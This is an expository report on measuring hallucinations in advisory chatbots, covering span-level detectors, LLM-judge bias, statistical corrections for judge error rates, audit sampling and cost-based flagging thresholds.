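5. A small neural network, trained on labelled tokens, turns Δ*h*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ into a probability that the token is unsupported.
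6. A smoothing step adjusts each probability towards its neighbours', because people usually mark whole phrases.

The idea is that the documents should change a supported token's activations coherently, and an invented token's activations more weakly or less coherently. On RAGTruth's question-answering data, CORTEX's average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was between 0.55 and 0.59 depending on the model. The best earlier method scored 0.42 to 0.46, and random guessing would score about 0.05. With Qwen3-8B, the difference alone (Δ*h*) scored 0.47, adding *c* raised the score to 0.53, and smoothing raised it to 0.59.

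CORTEX had a smaller advantage at deciding whether a whole answer contained an error, and one rival beat it with Llama 3.1 8B. All the rivals use model internals or token probabilities, so the results don't show whether CORTEX is better than an LLM judge or LettuceDetect. Common knowledge may also be a problem. If the model learned a fact in training, it might make little difference to add a document containing that fact, and a supported statement could look invented.

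| Detector | Output | Cost per answer | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checker | A verdict on each claim | Two or more model calls | Text only |
| LLM judge that returns segments | Quoted words and a category | One call to a large model | Text only |
| Token classifier | A probability for each token | One pass through a small model | Text, and labelled segments for training |
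| Probe | A score for the answer or a piece of it | Almost nothing, or one pass through a second model | Model internals, and labelled answers |
| CORTEX | A probability for each token | Two passes through an open-weight model | That model's internals, and labelled segments |

### What SHAM-Bench found

Huang and Lane built SHAM-Bench to test whether detectors that do well on one kind of text also work on others. They combined six datasets with human-marked errors into 6,461 examples covering six tasks: answering questions from supplied passages, answering without them, turning structured data into prose, writing biographies, summarising and translating. Only 875 examples involve answering from supplied passages, the task closest to an advisory chatbot's, and all of them come from RAGTruth.

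The researchers tested seven detectors. MiniCheck and AlignScore judge whole sentences. LettuceDetect and PsiloQA label tokens. FAVA and a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on RAGTruth generate text that shows the unsupported segments. GPT-5-mini returns segments when prompted, with no extra training.

This table shows average span F1 for the five detectors that can mark segments:

| Detector | RAGTruth questions | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries | FAVABench questions | Mean of six tasks |
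|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, fine-tuned on RAGTruth | 0.865 | 0.835 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.518 |
| LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth | 0.833 | 0.695 | 0.307 | 0.242 | 0.482 |
| FAVA | 0.695 | 0.761 | 0.310 | 0.235 | 0.381 |
| PsiloQA | 0.072 | 0.053 | 0.225 | 0.210 | 0.239 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.603 | 0.541 | 0.387 | 0.260 | 0.498 |

The fine-tuned Llama 2 model had the highest mean, but its score dropped from 0.835 on familiar summaries to 0.323 on summaries from another dataset. LettuceDetect's score dropped similarly. GPT-5-mini did worse than both on RAGTruth, but its scores varied much less between tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.19 for the Llama 2 model and 0.21 for LettuceDetect.

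GPT-5-mini also had the best mean, 0.691, when the researchers scored whole sentences. LettuceDetect and the Llama 2 model both scored 0.638, and MiniCheck scored 0.632. GPT-5-mini may have had an advantage because GPT-5 retrieved the evidence for the datasets that came without any. Those datasets make up two of the three tasks on which GPT-5-mini had the best span F1.

Even the high scores on RAGTruth are less impressive than they look, because SHAM-Bench averages F1 over all answers, including those without errors. This favours detectors that mark little. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small model that the researchers also prompted, rarely marked anything and averaged only 0.28 on examples that contained errors, but it scored 0.670 on the RAGTruth questions, more than GPT-5-mini.

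Detectors seem to learn from their training data how common errors are, as well as what they look like. In PsiloQA's training set, 96% of the examples contain an error, and the detector marks far too much text when errors are rare. The Llama 2 model was trained on summaries with few errors and marks too little text when errors are common. An advisory service where only 3% of answers contain a serious error would be a difficult setting for a detector like PsiloQA.

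Every model tested did better when it could reason before replying. GPT-5-mini's mean score rose from 0.425 to 0.498, and that of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rose from 0.298 to 0.442. Automatic prompt rewriting, which had only five examples per task to learn from, improved some tasks and made others worse. An operator that adjusts a prompt until it handles a few known errors could easily get the same mixed results.

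GPT-5-mini marked at least part of 7,542 (74.9%) of the 10,066 segments that annotators had marked. Its marks were often imprecise, and those that ran past the annotators' segment were 23 words too long on average, enough to include an extra sentence.

Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify the 2,524 segments that GPT-5-mini missed completely. GPT-5.4 attributed 64% to annotator mistakes. The rest were mostly subtle errors, such as a claim slightly broader than its source or a small added detail. Nobody checked this classification by hand, so the 64% is only a rough estimate. If it is about right, GPT-5-mini missed roughly 900 real errors.

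### Code, tool output and structured documents

Advisory chatbots increasingly answer from more than prose. A benefits service may give its model a calculator's output, or a bank may provide a table of fees. Kovács and colleagues tested detectors on such material, using 74,285 new examples based on computer code, software tool output, research papers, software documentation, and Wikipedia pages with their headings and tables intact. They started from correct answers and had a model change a few words in half of them, so they knew where each error was.

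They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, to return unsupported segments, and compared it with gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model that had only a prompt. The scores are span F1:

| Source | Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B | gpt-oss-120b, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.602 | 0.177 |
| Tool output | 0.719 | 0.331 |
| Research papers | 0.749 | 0.602 |
| Software documentation | 0.866 | 0.666 |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.817 | 0.658 |

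On code, an older version of LettuceDetect scored 0.17. The best prompted judge, Nemotron-3-Ultra, reached 0.22 even with instructions written for the task. Nemotron found 59% of the wrong text, but only 13% of what it marked was wrong. The judges tended to treat correct new code as invented because it didn't appear in the source files. A judge could similarly treat a figure as invented when a chatbot has correctly calculated it from a table.

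The fine-tuned model's lead probably overstates its advantage on real errors, because the researchers planted the errors in its training data by the same method as those in the test. It scored 0.574 on RAGTruth, where the errors arose naturally and people marked them. The results still suggest that operators should separately test their detectors on chatbot answers that use calculators or tables.

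### Probes compared with judges

Parchiev and colleagues compared probes and judges on the same RAGTruth answers. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Questions | Summaries | Structured data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe on each task | 0.880 | 0.828 | 0.853 |
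| Qwen3-4B judge, fine-tuned | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3-4B judge, prompted | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 |
| GPT-5.4-mini judge, prompted | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 |

The probes read the activations of Qwen3-4B, which also served as a judge. They did much better than asking the model for a verdict, which suggests that its activations contain information it doesn't use when prompted. Fine-tuning the model as a judge worked better still.

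Parchiev and colleagues recommend probes when labelled examples are scarce and fine-tuned judges when they are plentiful. Their results support using fine-tuned judges when there are many labels. The recommendation for probes relies more on earlier work, because both kinds of detector were given the full set of labels in this comparison. An operator with few labels could also start with a prompted judge, since GPT-5.4-mini roughly matched the probes without any training.

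The researchers also tried scores based only on how uncertain a model seems about its own words. In a separate test with answers from Qwen3-4B, these scores reached an AUROC of at most 0.69, compared with 0.846 for GPT-5.4-mini as a judge.

In another experiment, Parchiev and colleagues used detectors as guardrails for an assistant that answers from records of past conversations. One check tested whether the retrieved records could answer the question, and the other tested whether they supported the answer. With GPT-5.4-mini doing both checks, accuracy on the answers that users received rose from 62.4% to 79.3%. But the assistant declined 35.9% of questions, so the share of all questions that got a correct answer fell from 62.4% to about 51%. Declining that many questions to improve accuracy may be worthwhile for an assistant that advises on drug doses, but not for one that gives library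 opening hours.

### Confident errors in financial answers

A model's uncertainty is little help in detecting a mistake the model makes every time. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested whether a probe can detect such errors in answers about company accounts. Three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters read extracts from financial filings and calculated figures such as percentage changes. Software checked each answer against the known result.

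Wang then had each model answer the same question eight more times and called the original answer confident if all eight new answers agreed with it. On FinQA, a set of about 6,100 questions written by financial analysts, 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

The probe was a logistic regression on activations from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Wang compared it with cheap signals from the model's output, such as the probability the model gave to its own words and its reply when asked whether its answer was true. These are the AUROC scores among confident FinQA answers:

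| Model | Best output signal | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.701 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.624 | 0.755 |

The output signals performed close to chance. The probe helped most where they failed, especially when a model had found the right figures but used the wrong operation or got the sign wrong. The gain is smaller than it first appears, because in a smaller trial a probe on a model with random, untrained weights still scored 0.625 using only surface features of the text.

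Wang also simulated human review of Qwen3-8B's answers. Reviewers who read only the 20% of answers that the probe scored as most likely to be wrong would find 45% of the errors. If they read the same number of answers, they would find 37% by using the model's evaluation of its own answers to choose which to read, and 20% by choosing at random.

This kind of probe needs the activations of the model that wrote the answer, so the operator has to host that model. GOV.UK Chat runs on Claude, a closed model, so GDS could not add the probe to it. Wang's study doesn't show that a bank should switch to a self-hosted model to use the probe, because it covered only numerical questions and didn't compare the probe with a judge that checks answers against the source.

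The probe also performed worse outside the dataset it was trained on. When Wang trained it on FinQA and tested it on TAT-QA, another set of financial questions, or the reverse, AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16. The probe then usually did worse than the free output signals. Performance fell even though both datasets ask about company accounts, so a bank can't assume that a probe trained on mortgage questions will work for pensions.

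### Biases in LLM judges

LLM judges have preferences unrelated to whether an answer is right. The best known is a preference for text from the same model or model family. An operator that uses one company's models to both write and check answers may therefore get overly favorable results.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) looked for this preference in judges that pass or fail outputs on specific criteria. They began with criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains commas. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass their own failing outputs than those of unrelated models. With a bias of that size, a judge in the hypothetical service would miss 90 of the day's 300 serious errors instead of 60.

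On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more vulnerable than criteria about accuracy. Not all models showed the bias, and Llama 4 Maverick graded its own medical answers more harshly than other models'. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias in the verifiable tests but didn't remove it.

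*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges choosing the better of two answers favoured their own model family. The study compared how much support different judges gave the same family's answers, so that better answers wouldn't be mistaken for favouritism. In all four families tested, the judge from the same family gave 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the others did. The order of the answers mattered more, and swapping them changed the judges' choice in 55.4% of cases. An operator that uses a judge to compare two versions of its chatbot should run every comparison in both orders.

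Other studies found less bias or none. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges favoured their own model families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference in any of the three families it examined.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence for grounding checks. It planted contradictions in RAG answers and gave judges the sources. Judges were only 0.5 percentage points less likely to catch an error in an answer from their own model, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points less likely to 1.7 points more likely. A judge is probably less able to favour its own model when comparing a date with a source than when deciding which answer is better.

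Using a judge from a different family is still an easy precaution. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared commercial RAG products using a panel of judges from several families, because any single judge might have shared a family with one of the products. For everyday monitoring, an operator could run the panel on only a sample of answers and check whether its usual judge is consistently more lenient than the panel.

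### Testing a detector on live traffic

A benchmark score is a poor guide to how well a detector will work in a live service. On the code test by Kovács and colleagues, about half the answers contained an error. MiniCheck had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50, so it flagged practically every answer. Its F1 of 0.67 was still the highest of the four detectors that judged whole answers. In the hypothetical service, flagging everything would give a precision of 3% and send reviewers all 10,000 answers a day.

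Detectors may also get worse as chatbots get better. Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, tested detectors on financial answers from two models, the very small Qwen3-0.6B and the more capable GPT-4.1 mini:

| Detector | Recall on Qwen3-0.6B's answers | Recall on GPT-4.1 mini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 39.8% |
| Ragas | 89.8% | 77.1% |
| RefChecker | 68.8% | 12.1% |

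Tan and colleagues suggest that the stronger model's errors are subtler and appear in fluent, reasonable text. Some of the drop in recall could come from the labels, because LettuceDetect and LLM judges decided which answers were wrong. But the drop is consistent with SHAM-Bench, where GPT-5-mini missed subtle errors. With 300 serious errors a day, a fall in recall from 93% to 66% would raise the number missed from about 21 to about 101.

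An operator should test a detector on its own chatbot's answers before relying on it. The test set should contain recent questions with the passages the search returned, and people should mark the errors in the answers without seeing the detector's output. Serious errors are rare, so the operator will probably also need to plant some by moving a deadline a month, changing "weekly" to "monthly" or deleting "only". The operator should report results for planted and natural errors separately, because one kind may be much easier to detect than the other.

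The useful test results are the detector's recall on serious errors and the share of good answers it wrongly flags (80% and 5% in the hypothetical service), both measured at the threshold the service will use. The operator should break these figures down by topic and type of error, since a detector with good overall figures could still miss most wrong deadlines. The operator should also repeat the test whenever the chatbot's model, the judge's model or the prompt changes.

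## Estimating how often the chatbot is wrong

The share of answers that a detector flags can differ from the chatbot's error rate, because the detector flags some good answers and misses some wrong ones. In the hypothetical service, the detector flags 725 of the day's 10,000 answers, or 7.25%, but only 300 of the 10,000, or 3%, contain a serious error. The flag rate is too high because the detector wrongly flags 485 good answers and misses only 60 wrong ones. If more than 20% of answers were wrong, the same detector's misses would outnumber its false flags, and the flag rate would be lower than the error rate.

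### Correcting the flag rate

Medical screening tests have the same problem, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction for them in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. The correction uses two properties of the detector:

- sensitivity, another name for recall: the share of wrong answers that the detector flags (80% here)
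- specificity: the share of good answers that it leaves unflagged (95% here)

The flags are a mixture of wrong answers caught and good answers wrongly flagged:

flag rate = sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)

Solving for the error rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

error rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the hypothetical service, this gives (0.0725 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0225 / 0.75 = 0.03, which matches the true rate of 3%.

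In practice the operator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have graded, and a small mistake in specificity does a lot of damage:

| Specificity used in the formula | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| 92% | −1.0%, which is impossible |
| 94% | 1.7% |
| 95% (the true value) | 3.0% |
| 96% | 4.3% |

A one-point mistake in specificity moves the estimate by about 1.3 points. Sensitivity matters much less, since using 70% or 90% instead of 80% gives an estimate of 3.5% or 2.6%. Because nearly all the answers are good, one point of specificity affects 97 answers a day, while ten points of sensitivity affect only 30. Reviewers would have to grade about 7,300 good answers to measure specificity to within half a point.

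The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 0.75 here and would be zero for a detector that flagged good and bad answers equally often. The closer J is to zero, the more the division magnifies any error in the other figures. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for the same judge on biology answers from two small models and found 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. Using one model's calibration for both could make the more accurate model look less accurate, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also warns against applying a judge's error rates from one system to another. This is another reason to retest the detector whenever the chatbot's model changes.

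### Why the audit must include unflagged answers

The graded answers should come from an audit sample drawn at random from all live traffic, flagged or not. If the operator's staff graded only the 725 flagged answers, they would find 240 serious errors and might report an error rate of 2.4%. They would miss the 60 wrong answers that pass unflagged each day, and the detector's recall would appear to be 100%.

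Statisticians call this verification bias. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what a set of grades establishes without assumptions about the unchecked answers. For the hypothetical service, the 725 graded flags show only that the error rate is between 2.4%, if all the other answers are right, and 95.15%, if they are all wrong. The upper figure is absurd, but finding where the rate lies in that range requires a sample of the unflagged answers.

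Only 60 of the 9,275 unflagged answers are seriously wrong, so a reviewer will read about 155 for each error found. Moving that reviewer to the flagged answers, where one in three is wrong, would catch more errors today, but the operator would no longer know how many it was missing.

### What a small sample can show

Suppose reviewers grade 50 randomly chosen answers and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 5.8%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 5.8%, or 580 serious errors a day. At the actual rate of 3%, an operator that audited 50 answers a week would find no errors in about 22% of weeks.

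| Answers graded, none of them wrong | Highest error rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of answers graded.

If reviewers find errors, the operator should report a confidence interval with the error rate. Six errors in 200 answers is a rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1% to 6.4%. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point either way would take about 1,100 graded answers, and narrowing it to half a point would take about 4,500. An operator can build up samples of that size over several weeks if the service changes little during that time.

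These margins account only for random variation in which answers were sampled. If reviewers wrongly failed 1% of good answers, they would measure a true error rate of 3% as almost 4%, however many answers they graded.

### Prediction-powered inference

The audit sample is accurate but small, while the detector covers every answer but makes mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for combining the two kinds of data. To estimate an error rate, the operator scores each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is good, once by the detector and, in the audit sample, once by a person. Then

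error rate = detector's mean over all traffic + mean of (human score − detector score) in the audit sample

The second term, called the rectifier, corrects for the detector's average error. The method requires no assumptions about how good the detector is, but the audited answers must be a random sample of the same traffic. For a simple average like this one, the method is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used.

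Suppose reviewers audit 200 of the day's answers and find 6 seriously wrong. The detector flagged 5 of those 6, along with 10 good answers.

1. The detector's mean over all traffic is 7.25%.
2. The missed error scores +1, the 10 false flags score −1 each, and the other 189 answers score 0. The mean difference is −9/200, or −4.5 percentage points.
3. The estimate is 7.25 − 4.5 = 2.75%.

Over many such samples the correction would average −4.25 points and the estimate 3%. But the human grades alone would also average 3%, so the detector is worth including only if it narrows the margin of error. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for each method. Applied to the hypothetical service with 200 audited answers, they give these approximate margins:

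| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±4.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.2 |
| Human grades alone | ±2.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±2.1 |

The basic version of prediction-powered inference does worse than ignoring the detector. With errors this rare, the detector's false flags outnumber the errors themselves, so correcting for them adds more noise than the detector removes. The tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the detector a weight λ:

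error rate = human mean in the sample + λ × (detector's mean over all traffic − detector's mean in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 gives an estimate based only on the human grades. The best value here is about 0.32. In the example, the detector flagged 7.5% of the sample and 7.25% of all traffic, so the estimate is 3.0 + 0.32 × (7.25 − 7.5), or about 2.9%. With 200 human grades, the tuned method is as precise as about 260 human grades alone.

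That saving is modest, and published tests suggest that it is often hard to reduce human work by using a judge. Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another's answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Under ideal conditions, a Rogan-Gladen correction needed fewer human labels than a random audit in only 6 of the 56 pairings. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as auditing GPT-5.5 directly. By the same formula, the hypothetical service's detector would need about three times as many labels as a random audit.

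Researchers have started to build prediction-powered inference into evaluations that use LLM judges. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a free software package that applies the tuned method automatically. In one demonstration, it compares three models on 80 items each, using 25 human labels to correct the judge. The package does not report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. By Arawjo's rule of thumb, a judge is worthwhile if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The hypothetical detector falls between these thresholds, at 0.24.

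*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the tuned method with automatic metrics, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses judges' predictions to rank models with less human feedback. The ranking study also proves that the estimates lose their usual guarantee of precision if the chance of asking a person shrinks towards zero, so an operator with a good judge can audit fewer answers but can't phase out the audit.

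The Rogan-Gladen correction has one advantage. It can still be used with an old audit when the error rate has changed, provided the detector's sensitivity and specificity have not. Suppose the error rate has doubled to 6% since the last audit, which raises the flag rate to 9.5%. Prediction-powered inference with the old correction of −4.25 points gives 5.25%, which is too low, but the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct 6%. Lee and colleagues favour it for this reason. However, Fiedler's results show that a judge's sensitivity and specificity can change along with the answers it reads. A fresh audit avoids the need to assume that they stay the same.

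### Dividing the sample by topic and stakes

A single error rate can hide a dangerous topic. An operator can divide its traffic into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. Suppose the hypothetical service handles three kinds of question, and reviewers grade 100 answers of each kind:

| Topic | Answers per day | Errors in 100 graded |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility and deadlines | 2,000 | 8 |
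| Forms and payments | 3,000 | 3 |
| Offices and opening hours | 5,000 | 1 |

The reviewers found 12 errors in 300 answers, or 4%, but the sample contains too many questions about eligibility. To estimate the service's error rate, the operator has to weight each topic's error rate by its share of traffic: 0.2 × 8% + 0.3 × 3% + 0.5 × 1% = 3%.

Sampling the eligibility questions more heavily is still sensible, since a mistake there can leave someone without a benefit. But 8 errors in 100 eligibility answers gives a confidence interval from about 3.5% to 15%. The limits on small samples apply to each topic separately, so 50 answers about deadlines with no errors are consistent with an error rate as high as 5.8%.

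Sampling the same number of answers from each group makes the overall estimate less precise when the groups differ greatly in size. Choi and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, grouped by how confident the model said it was. With 200 labels, estimates of the model's accuracy were typically off by 4.6 percentage points when the labels were split equally among the groups, and by 2.5 points when they were split in proportion to group size. The stated confidence didn't have to be accurate, because the researchers used it only to form the groups.

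The detector's flags can also define the groups. In the hypothetical service, the most efficient way to split 200 audits is about 63 flagged answers and 137 unflagged ones. By the standard formula, this narrows the margin from ±2.4 points to about ±1.5. But the 137 unflagged answers will contain only about one serious error on average, too few for the formula to be reliable. Even if reviewers found none, the detector could be missing about 200 errors a day instead of 60. An operator that mainly wants to know what its detector misses should grade more unflagged answers than this split includes.

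### The error rate of a Korean financial service

Published error rates for live advisory chatbots are rare. Cho and colleagues report one from an internal field test of a financial chatbot already in service in Korea. Human assessors went through 2,265 answers and flagged 960 as having some kind of error. The flags covered hallucinations but also outdated source documents, mishandled attacks on the chatbot and answers that needed trimming. Experts then inspected 434 of the 960 in detail and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, or 51.6%. The researchers applied that share to all 960:

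0.516 × 960 / 2,265 = 21.9%

The calculation assumes that the 434 inspected answers were typical of the 960, but Cho and colleagues don't explain how those answers were chosen. If the inspectors took the most suspicious cases first, the other 526 would contain fewer hallucinations than assumed. The overall rate could be anywhere from 9.9% (224 / 2,265), if none of the 526 were hallucinations, to 33.1%, if all of them were. If the 434 were chosen at random, the range from sampling error alone would be about 20% to 23%.

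It also assumes that the assessors missed no hallucinations in the 1,305 answers they didn't flag. If 5% of those contained one, the estimate would rise to about 25%. Auditing only a detector's flags leaves the same gap, except that here people did the first check. Checking a random sample of the unflagged answers would have provided an estimate of how many hallucinations the assessors missed.

Even if the 21.9% figure is correct, it is not the share of users who received seriously wrong advice, because Cho and colleagues count false refusals and irrelevant answers as hallucinations. The 224 confirmed cases include 65 false acceptances, 11 false refusals and 21 irrelevant answers. Leaving out the last two groups lowers the estimate to 18.8%. The researchers didn't grade severity, and the questions in an internal test may be harder than those customers ask. The figure is good evidence that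 a chatbot in service can hallucinate often, but a bank should not use it as an estimate for its own chatbot.

### Developers' figures from production-like traffic

Model developers can test on far more conversations than most operators can. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2, released that December. According to Aigazine, on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, 8.8% of responses contained at least one major error.

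An AI model with web access did the grading. If 5.8% is the grader's raw count, it is the share of responses the grader flagged, which may differ from the share that were bad. For illustration, if the grader caught 90% of the bad responses and wrongly failed 2% of the good ones, the Rogan-Gladen correction would give (0.058 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 4.3%. The 5.8% figure also describes a general assistant answering all kinds of questions, so it is of little use in predicting how often a benefits chatbot will misread its own guidance.

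Other published figures give only the relative change in errors, which is easy to mistake for an error rate. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than an earlier model on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. The error rate could have fallen from 30% to about 19%, or from 3% to about 1.9%. Flagged conversations are also a selected sample, because users flag only the errors they notice.

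OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores on its difficult safety tests do not show how often failures occur in typical use. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. OpenAI's launch post reported the model's highest score across effort settings, but an operator will usually run a chatbot at one setting.

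An operator could adapt OpenAI's method for estimating how often a new model produces disallowed content. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had the new model write its own final reply to each, and labelled those replies automatically. A tax office could do the same with last month's questions before switching models, and have people grade a random sample of the new replies.

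### Judge-expert agreement in Ghana

Some teams check an LLM judge against experts once and then rely on its scores. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pezego-HITL* for a system that drafts pest-control advice for farmers in Ghana. Agricultural extension officers, the government advisers who check the drafts, reviewed 135 reports at training workshops. They accepted 116 and made substantive changes to 19. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, caught 16 of the 19 and wrongly flagged 2 of the 116 they had accepted.

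The paper gives the agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Raw agreement has the same weakness as accuracy, because a judge that approved every report would score 86% but have a kappa of 0. The published counts imply a kappa of 0.84 and raw agreement of 96%, not the 0.77 and 91.9% reported in the paper, so at least one of its figures is wrong. This judge did well on either set of figures. By contrast, Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, found that four small models had raw agreement of only 51.5% to 69.1% with the annotations in 49 compliance cases.

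Kappa still can't replace an audit, partly because it depends on how common errors are. The hypothetical service's detector would have a kappa of 0.75 on a test set where half the answers were wrong, but only 0.44 on live traffic where 3% are wrong. Arawjo also warns against using a judge's raw scores just because agreement is high. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a judge with "substantial agreement" produced a difference that looked highly significant but wasn't real.

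Li and colleagues then ran the judge on the system's answers to 1,240 simulated queries, and it rated 94% of them as compliant with pesticide rules and other policies. No expert graded those answers, and real farmers may describe their problems less clearly than simulated reports do. The 94% is also uncertain because the judge wrongly flagged 2 of 116 good reports, which is compatible with a true false-flag rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 6%. At 6%, false flags alone could account for every failure the judge reported, while at 0.2%, correcting for the judge's errors would put the failure rate at about 7%. Grading a few hundred randomly chosen answers to real farmers' questions would give a more useful estimate.

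## Setting the threshold for flagging a single answer

A detector gives each answer a score, and the operator decides how high the score must be before the answer gets a flag. If a higher score means that an error is more likely, lowering the threshold catches more errors but also flags more good answers. The hypothetical service's detector might perform like this at three thresholds, where the middle row is the one in use and the other two are further invented examples:

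| Threshold | Serious errors flagged, out of 300 | Good answers flagged, out of 9,700 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 285 | 1,940 | 13% |
| Middle | 240 | 485 | 33% |
| High | 150 | 97 | 61% |

The best row depends on how common errors are, how much harm they do, and what happens to an answer after the detector flags it.

### Base rates and flag precision

The base rate is the share of all answers that contain a serious error. At 3%, 240 of the service's 725 daily flags are right, a precision of 33%. If the base rate fell to 0.5%, the same detector would flag 40 of the 50 wrong answers and about 498 of the 9,950 good ones. Precision would be about 7%, and reviewers would read about 13 flagged answers for each error they found. To restore 33% precision without missing more errors, the detector would have to flag only 0.8% of good answers instead of 5%.

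A British benefits tool shows the same effect in practice, although it is not a chatbot. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses it to screen about two million messages a month from benefit claimants to their case managers. The tool looks for words and phrases that suggest a risk of harm, estimates the probability that the message is urgent, and flags the message if that probability is above a threshold. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a transparency record from October 2025, gives a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7% for 2024, and notes that "low precision is expected for this rare outcome".

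About 1% of the messages in the data DWP used to build the tool were urgent. If the share in live traffic is similar, the published figures imply that the tool wrongly flags about 4.4% of non-urgent messages. It would then distinguish urgent from non-urgent messages almost as well as the hypothetical detector, with lower precision mainly because urgent messages are rarer. The recall figure is less certain because the staff who labelled the data marked messages as urgent only if they contained particular keywords, so an urgent message without those keywords may count as non-urgent.

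DWP can tolerate low precision because a flag only changes the order in which staff handle messages. Flagged messages appear in red on a case manager's dashboard, and staff still read all the others, so an urgent message the tool misses gets a later reply. But in most chatbot services, nobody reads the unflagged answers apart from a small audit sample, so most errors the detector misses go uncorrected.

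### When a review is worth its cost

An operator can work out a threshold from the cost of a review and the harm of a missed error. Let *q* be the probability that an answer is seriously wrong, *c* the cost of reviewing it, and *h* the harm if nobody catches the error. Leaving the answer unflagged has an expected cost of *q* × *h*. Flagging it costs *c*, assuming that the review catches the error in time to prevent the harm. Flagging is therefore cheaper when *q* × *h* is greater than *c*, or

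flag when *q* > *c* / *h*

Suppose a review costs £4. If a missed error costs the user £200, the operator should flag any answer with more than a 2% chance of being wrong. At exactly 2%, reviewers read an average of 50 answers to find one error, so the operator spends £200 to prevent £200 of harm. If a missed error costs only £10, the threshold is 40%.

| | Harm of £200 | Harm of £10 |
|---|---|---|
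| Flag when the probability of error exceeds | 2% | 40% |
| Cost of reviewing the day's 725 flagged answers | £2,900 | £2,900 |
| Harm prevented by catching 240 errors | £48,000 | £2,400 |

If each wrong answer causes £10 of harm, reviewing every flagged answer loses £500 a day. But the 33% precision is an average, and some flagged answers may be 90% likely to be wrong while others are only 5% likely. Reviewing only those more than 40% likely to be wrong would still be worthwhile.

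If reviewers catch only a share *s* of the errors they read, the threshold rises to *c* / (*s* × *h*). If they catch 80%, it would be 2.5% for the £200 harm and 50% for the £10 harm. If there are too few reviewers for all the answers above the threshold, they should start with the answers that have the highest expected harm, *q* × *h*. An answer with a 10% chance of a £200 error (an expected harm of £20) comes before one with a 90% chance of a £10 error (£9).

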